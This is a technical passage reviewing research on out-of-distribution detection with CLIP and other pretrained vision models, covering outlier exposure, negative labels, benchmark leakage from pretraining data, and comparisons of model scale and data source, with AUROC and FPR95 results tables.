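*Exposing Outlier Exposure* (Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues, 2022) compares CLIP without any training images to the same model after training on outliers. Its task is simpler than the standard ImageNet test. One class of a dataset, such as airplanes, counts as normal, and the detector must find images of all the other classes. The paper repeats this for each class and averages the AUROC.

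Without training, the detector compares an image with two texts, "a photo of a [class]" and "a photo of something". If $s_{\text{class}}$ and $s_{\text{some}}$ are the two similarities, the outlier score is

$$\frac{e^{100\,s_{\text{some}}}}{e^{100\,s_{\text{class}}}+e^{100\,s_{\text{some}}}}$$

This outlier score is 1 minus NegLabel's score with one ID name, one negative label and a temperature of 0.01. As an invented example, suppose a photograph of an airplane has a similarity of 0.28 to its class name and 0.24 to "something". Its outlier score is 0.02. A photograph of a ship with similarities of 0.22 and 0.24 to the same two texts scores 0.88. "Something" fits both images equally well and serves as a reference level, so only images that fit the class name clearly better than "something" pass as normal.

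For the comparison, Liznerski and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP to give low scores to images of the normal class and high scores to auxiliary images. The auxiliary images came from 80 million tiny web pictures for CIFAR-10, and from ImageNet-22K, a much larger collection that contains the 1,000-class ImageNet, for the objects, birds and textures. The last column of the table shows results for an ordinary network trained on normal images and outliers without pretraining. All figures are AUROC.

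| Dataset | CLIP, no training images | CLIP, tuned with outliers | No pretraining, trained with outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-30 (objects) | 99.88% | 99.90% | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.5% | 99.6% | 96.1% |
| CUB (bird species) | 97.1% | 97.5% | 84.1% |
| DTD (textures) | 90.2% | 94.6% | 73.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 89.0% | 94.7% | 86.4% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 59.0% | 96.0% | 98.4% |

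This is strong evidence for pretraining. With no images from the task, CLIP does better than the network trained on outliers on every dataset except digits, and on ImageNet-30 it leaves almost no room for improvement. But tuning helps on the other datasets, by 4 to 6 points on textures and clothing and by 37 points on digits. This gain can't all be attributed to the outliers, because the tuned model was also trained on images of the normal class and the untuned one was not.

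A single vague alternative such as "something" also looks better on this task than it might with more classes. With 1,000 ID classes, many outliers will resemble at least one class name more than they resemble "something". Liznerski and colleagues found a similar effect in networks without pretraining, which needed more outlier images when many classes counted as normal.

Their experiments also never needed a very large outlier set. About 256 random images were enough for an ordinary classifier to beat the best earlier method on ImageNet-30. The choice of images mattered more than the number. In a test with ten ImageNet classes, they searched for the best and worst single outlier to train on, and the classifier's AUROC was 75.5% with the best and 26.3% with the worst. The search used the test results, so nobody could rely on finding the best image this way in practice.

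### Ten pictures of the right kind

A few outlier images can still improve a strong pretrained model if they show what the detector will meet. Fort and colleagues used a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, about 14 million labelled images, and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-100. (ImageNet-21K and ImageNet-22K are names for essentially the same collection.) They then trained a small classifier on the network's output vectors, with CIFAR-100's classes and the ten classes of CIFAR-10 as possible answers. The score was the total probability of the CIFAR-100 classes. The table gives AUROC for telling CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 images:

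| Outlier images per class | Not fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 | Fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 96.23% |
| 1 | 88.73% | 98.70% |
| 2 | 92.94% | 99.02% |
| 10 | 95.73% | 99.46% |
| 100 | 97.70% | 99.67% |

One outlier image per class, ten in all, removes about two thirds of the remaining error. Part of this reduction may come from a change of score, since the result without outliers uses the distance from an image's vector to the nearest class instead of a probability. Fine-tuning on images of the ID classes also matters, since the fine-tuned network does slightly better with no outliers than the other network does with 100.

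However, the training outliers came from the same classes as the test outliers. A detector trained on one picture each of a cat, a truck and so on then had to reject other cats and trucks. This is like giving CLIP the true outlier names, and it provides little evidence about unexpected outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues' older experiments are better evidence for a general benefit because they tested kinds of outlier absent from training, but their networks had no broad pretraining.

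Fort and colleagues' setting occurs in practice. They mention teams that are willing to collect a few known outliers for safety, and systems that are retrained regularly and can include each outlier found so far. For example, a factory that keeps finding the same kind of stone among its almonds can train on images of those stones, so it has no reason to depend on negative labels from a dictionary.

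The benefit was larger for bacterial DNA. The researchers pretrained a model on DNA sequences and fine-tuned it to recognise ten classes of bacteria. Classes that scientists discovered later served as outliers. A few examples from each outlier class raised AUROC from 76.73% to 88.48%. There was more room for improvement than with photographs, and the examples again came from the same outlier classes used in the test.

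### Outlier images in newer methods

Researchers still give CLIP outlier images, but they now usually synthesize them. The survey by Li and colleagues lists several methods besides ID-like prompts, which uses crops, and LoCoOp, which uses background regions. TagFog cuts images up and rearranges the pieces, CATEX applies random perturbations, and CLIP-driven outlier synthesis mixes features of ID images. LAPT mixes images to fill the space between ID classes and outliers.

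Generating outliers still requires choosing which ones to generate. *RODEO* (2025) reports unsatisfactory results from outlier exposure when the auxiliary images are very different from the ID data. Its method finds labels for near outliers and then alters ID images with an image generator, guided by CLIP. A slightly altered image may still belong to its original class, so the method discards generated images that CLIP matches too closely with the ID data. The method still has to choose relevant outliers and remove ID images from them, as a curator would, but CLIP does much of this work. The filter will therefore fail if CLIP can't reliably recognise the ID class.

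Other methods take outliers from the images that arrive during use. *OODD* (2025) keeps a dictionary of features from likely outliers and updates it during the test, without any fine-tuning. The results on the standard ImageNet test show what such images add to CLIP with and without negative labels:

| Outlier set | FPR95, MCM | FPR95, MCM with dictionary | FPR95, NegLabel | FPR95, NegLabel with dictionary |
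|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 30.91% | 2.22% | 1.91% | 0.85% |
| SUN | 37.59% | 21.49% | 20.53% | 12.94% |
| Places | 44.69% | 44.76% | 35.59% | 30.68% |
| Textures | 57.77% | 30.69% | 43.56% | 30.67% |
| Average | 42.74% | 24.79% | 25.40% | 18.79% |

The dictionary of image features improves MCM about as much as 10,000 negative labels do. Using both works better than using either alone, so words evidently don't supply everything that images can. This is clearest on Textures, where both methods reach the same FPR95 with the dictionary and the negative labels add nothing further. As with AdaNeg, though, these outliers come from the test data, so the result doesn't show that outliers collected beforehand would help as much.

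### Has CLIP already seen the test?

Li and colleagues describe a problem they call OOD information leakage. CLIP's pretraining data probably contain the kinds of things that the tests use as outliers. They expect that the model may assign an outlier to an ID class because of categories it learned in pretraining. They also expect that a method that uses negative prompts may identify the test outliers directly instead of inferring that they don't belong to the ID classes, which would inflate published results.

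Whether this is a fault depends on what the test is meant to measure. If the user's class names alone decide what counts as an outlier, the detector is right to recognise a fern and reject it because the task is about dogs, and the model's existing information about ferns is not a problem. But a test made of common things can't show how the detector treats a newly invented object or a rare defect. The detector may pass the test by recognising the objects in it, which doesn't establish that it can reject an unfamiliar object when no label fits.

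Liznerski and colleagues raised the same doubt about their own results and called the use of pretrained models at least questionable. They answered it by citing Radford and colleagues, who looked for overlap between CLIP's pretraining data and its test datasets and found that leaving out the overlapping images made only an insignificant difference to performance on average. Liznerski and colleagues concluded that their experiments are a reasonable test of generalisation, but they kept the warning.

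The overlap analysis answers the charge that CLIP memorised the test images, but not Li and colleagues' objection, which is about categories rather than individual images. CLIP would learn what ferns look like from a million other photographs of them, even if none came from iNaturalist. Radford and colleagues also measured how well CLIP classifies images, not how well it rejects outliers, and they didn't retrain it without the overlapping data.

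A better test would be to train two CLIP models on the same data, but with pictures and captions of plants removed for one of them, and compare how well they reject the plants in iNaturalist. Researchers have already trained small models on 14 million images, and starting at that scale would take less compute. If both models did equally well, leakage would hardly matter for this kind of outlier.

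Some evidence already exists for ImageNet-21K, whose categories are known. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *ICONIC-444*, object to the ImageNet-OOD test set because its outliers come from ImageNet-21K, which many modern networks use for pretraining. The same objection applies to ImageNet-O. Adaloglou, Michels and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting Contrastive Language-Image Pretrained (CLIP) Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a simple classifier for the 1,000 ImageNet classes on the image vectors of each of several pretrained networks, then tested it on ImageNet-O and NINCO. The last two columns show results for the same networks after fine-tuning on those classes. All figures are AUROC.

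| Network | Pretraining images | ImageNet-O | NINCO | ImageNet-O, fine-tuned | NINCO, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-G | 2 billion, with captions | 92.9% | 90.4% | – | – |
| ViT-L | 14 million, with labels | 95.3% | 95.2% | 92.1% | 91.3% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 14 million, with labels | 94.9% | 95.4% | 85.8% | 88.8% |

The ViT-L has a sixth as many parameters as the CLIP model and was trained on less than a hundredth as many images, yet it detects outliers better. Its pretraining data included labelled images from the categories that ImageNet-O's outliers come from, and probably from many of NINCO's categories. Fine-tuning on the ID classes makes both models worse at detecting outliers, perhaps because they lose some of what they had learned about everything outside those classes.

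Leakage is only one possible explanation. ImageNet-21K also contains the ID classes, and clean labels may produce better features than web captions. But the comparison is hard to reconcile with the idea that enough captioned images make selection unimportant.

The 96% that Fort and colleagues reported "without outliers" has the same weakness, because ImageNet-21K includes labelled dogs, ships and trucks. They also tested a transformer pretrained on images without labels, which reached 88.78%. A transformer pretrained with labels reached 93.05% when its training was stopped early so that the two models classified CIFAR-100 about equally well. Labels for many kinds of things therefore seem to help, although the training methods also differed in other ways.

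### The source and size of the pretraining data

If curation has moved into pretraining, CLIP models trained on different data should differ in outlier detection even when they classify equally well. Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)*, found such a difference among 51 CLIP models using the MCM score. At equal ImageNet accuracy, models trained on OpenAI's data rejected outliers better than models trained on LAION on three of five outlier sets. Among models trained on data from the same source, the more accurate ones were generally better detectors. Models trained on LAION sets of 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion images all followed the same trend, so the source of the data affected detection more than its quantity did.

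We can't tell from the comparison what is better about OpenAI's data, which the company hasn't released. But it does mean that the amount of knowledge about outliers varies between CLIP models.

Tu and colleagues also tested CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet. Some were first trained on ImageNet-12K, a selection from the larger ImageNet collection, before the final training on 1,000 classes. The extra stage didn't make them more accurate, but they rejected outliers better on all five sets. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024), an extended version of the study, suggests that the wider range of categories helps the model keep its ability to generalise. Most of the additional categories are outliers for the 1,000-class task, so the extra stage is close to outlier exposure with labels. This is one of the clearest signs that a curated collection can still help a model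 with CLIP's pretraining.

The extended study adds the NINCO dataset and finds the same patterns on it. It also reports that filtering the pretraining data for quality improves detection in CLIP models with transformer image encoders. Selecting training images therefore still helps, even when they aren't chosen as outliers.

Adaloglou and colleagues' study of 25 image models is more favourable to scale. They used no class names or fine-tuning, and scored each test image by its similarity to the nearest ID training image. Among CLIP models, classification accuracy explained more than 92% of the variation in AUROC on each of four difficult dataset pairs. This is consistent with the wildlife-camera results, where more accurate models were worse detectors, because those models had trained on the ID classes. Tu and colleagues likewise found no clear correlation between accuracy and detection performance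 among CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet.

With class names, larger models improve much more on some outliers than on others. These are Adaloglou and colleagues' results for the highest softmax probability, with ImageNet-1k as ID:

| CLIP image encoder | Parameters | Pretraining data | AUROC, iNaturalist | AUROC, SUN | AUROC, NINCO | FPR95, NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86 million | OpenAI, 400 million | 89.55% | 91.93% | 72.44% | 83.09% |
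| ViT-L | 303 million | OpenAI, 400 million | 90.99% | 93.91% | 78.47% | 74.72% |
| ViT-H | 631 million | LAION, 2 billion | 90.45% | 91.50% | 82.99% | 74.24% |
| ViT-G | 1.8 billion | LAION, 2 billion | 90.55% | 92.75% | 83.38% | 71.30% |

ViT-G has 21 times as many parameters as the small model and was trained on five times as many images, but it still accepts 71% of NINCO's outliers and is hardly better on plants. Training on ID images helps more and requires no outliers. Adaloglou and colleagues used CLIP to assign class names to ImageNet's training images, then trained a linear layer on those labels, without any human labeling. ViT-G's FPR95 fell from 71.30% to 59.32% on NINCO and from 56.49% to 23.51% on iNaturalist. Training on the correct labels lowered it further, to 49.35% and 6.29%.

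The iNaturalist result for the small model is well below the 94.61% that Ming and colleagues reported for MCM. Adaloglou and colleagues attribute the gap to different CLIP weights, trained on different web data, but the temperature is at least as likely a cause. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues, who kept CLIP's default temperature, also got about 89%, while others who reran MCM came close to the original figure. The gap is therefore poor evidence about the effect of pretraining data.

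Using a larger model does not protect a detector against deliberately altered images. Adaloglou and colleagues altered CIFAR-10 images so that ViT-G's vector for each one resembled that of a random CIFAR-100 image. The changes were practically invisible, but AUROC fell from 94.2% to 49.5%, which is no better than guessing. Adding names of outliers is unlikely to help, because the altered image's vector no longer matches the name of what the image shows. *RODEO* generates outlier images to train detectors meant to withstand this kind of attack, a purpose that outlier names can't serve.

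### Where pretraining is thin

Captioned web images show some things far more often than others. CLIP's results on textures and digits in Liznerski and colleagues' experiments suggest this, as do its near-chance results on some satellite images. Li and colleagues recommend tests on tissue samples and satellite photographs because the categories in these images overlap less with what CLIP has learned.

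Curated outliers don't always work well in such areas. Liznerski and colleagues tried random photographs as outliers for MVTec-AD, a dataset of manufactured objects in which the anomalies are defects such as a damaged screw. AUROC was only 66% to 70%, and the number of photographs made little difference. A picture of a cat or a truck contains almost no information about damage to a screw. They cite a specialised method that uses a pretrained network and reaches about 99%. Other successful methods use outlier exposure with artificial defects created for the task.

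It is therefore more useful to distinguish relevant outliers from irrelevant ones than to choose between outliers and pretraining. Random images mostly repeat what CLIP has already learned about everyday objects, and they are irrelevant to defects. Outliers are most valuable between these two cases, when someone can collect or make pictures of likely problems that web captions seldom describe.

Krumpl and colleagues' ICONIC-444 is a good dataset for testing this. It contains 3.1 million pictures of small objects, mostly food, that a prototype sorting machine photographed as they fell. Each picture shows a different physical object, so CLIP's older training data can't include any of them. One task uses 12 types of wheat as its ID classes, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by eye. CLIP is unlikely to have learned the differences from web captions, so adding the name of a thirteenth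 type to the list of negative labels probably wouldn't help much.

Specialised training has the opposite weakness. Krumpl and colleagues trained small networks on these images from scratch and tried 22 detection methods. Only two dealt effectively with completely unrelated pictures, such as ordinary photographs from ImageNet and Places. A broadly pretrained model should find those outliers the easiest, so a practical sorting system might combine the two kinds of model, as Humblot-Renaux and colleagues did for other images.

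### Do newer models change the answer?

The question remains open with newer image encoders. Tu and colleagues' extended study compares CLIP with successors such as SigLIP and ViTamin and finds that no training method is best on everything. SigLIP is more robust to changes in the images, but its probabilities are a less reliable sign of whether its predictions are correct, which could be a problem for a detector that uses them as its score.

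With generative multimodal models, a user can instead ask in words whether a picture shows any of the listed classes. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) applies such a model to outlier detection. But these models don't always handle unusual images well. On *OODBench* (2026), GPT-4o's accuracy was 93% on ordinary images, 58% on an easier set of out-of-distribution images and 42% on a harder set. Gemini's figures were 88%, 52% and 35%. Asking Gemini to reason step by step raised its accuracy to 92% on ordinary images and 41% on the harder set, but left it at about 50% on the easier set.

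These figures measure correct answers about the images, not outlier rejection. The models of late 2026 are far ahead of GPT-4o and may do much better. They will also have trained on more data, most of it undisclosed, which makes it even harder to find an outlier that isn't in their training data. One solution is to photograph things that didn't exist when the training data were collected, such as newly released products, and test the model before the photos spread online.
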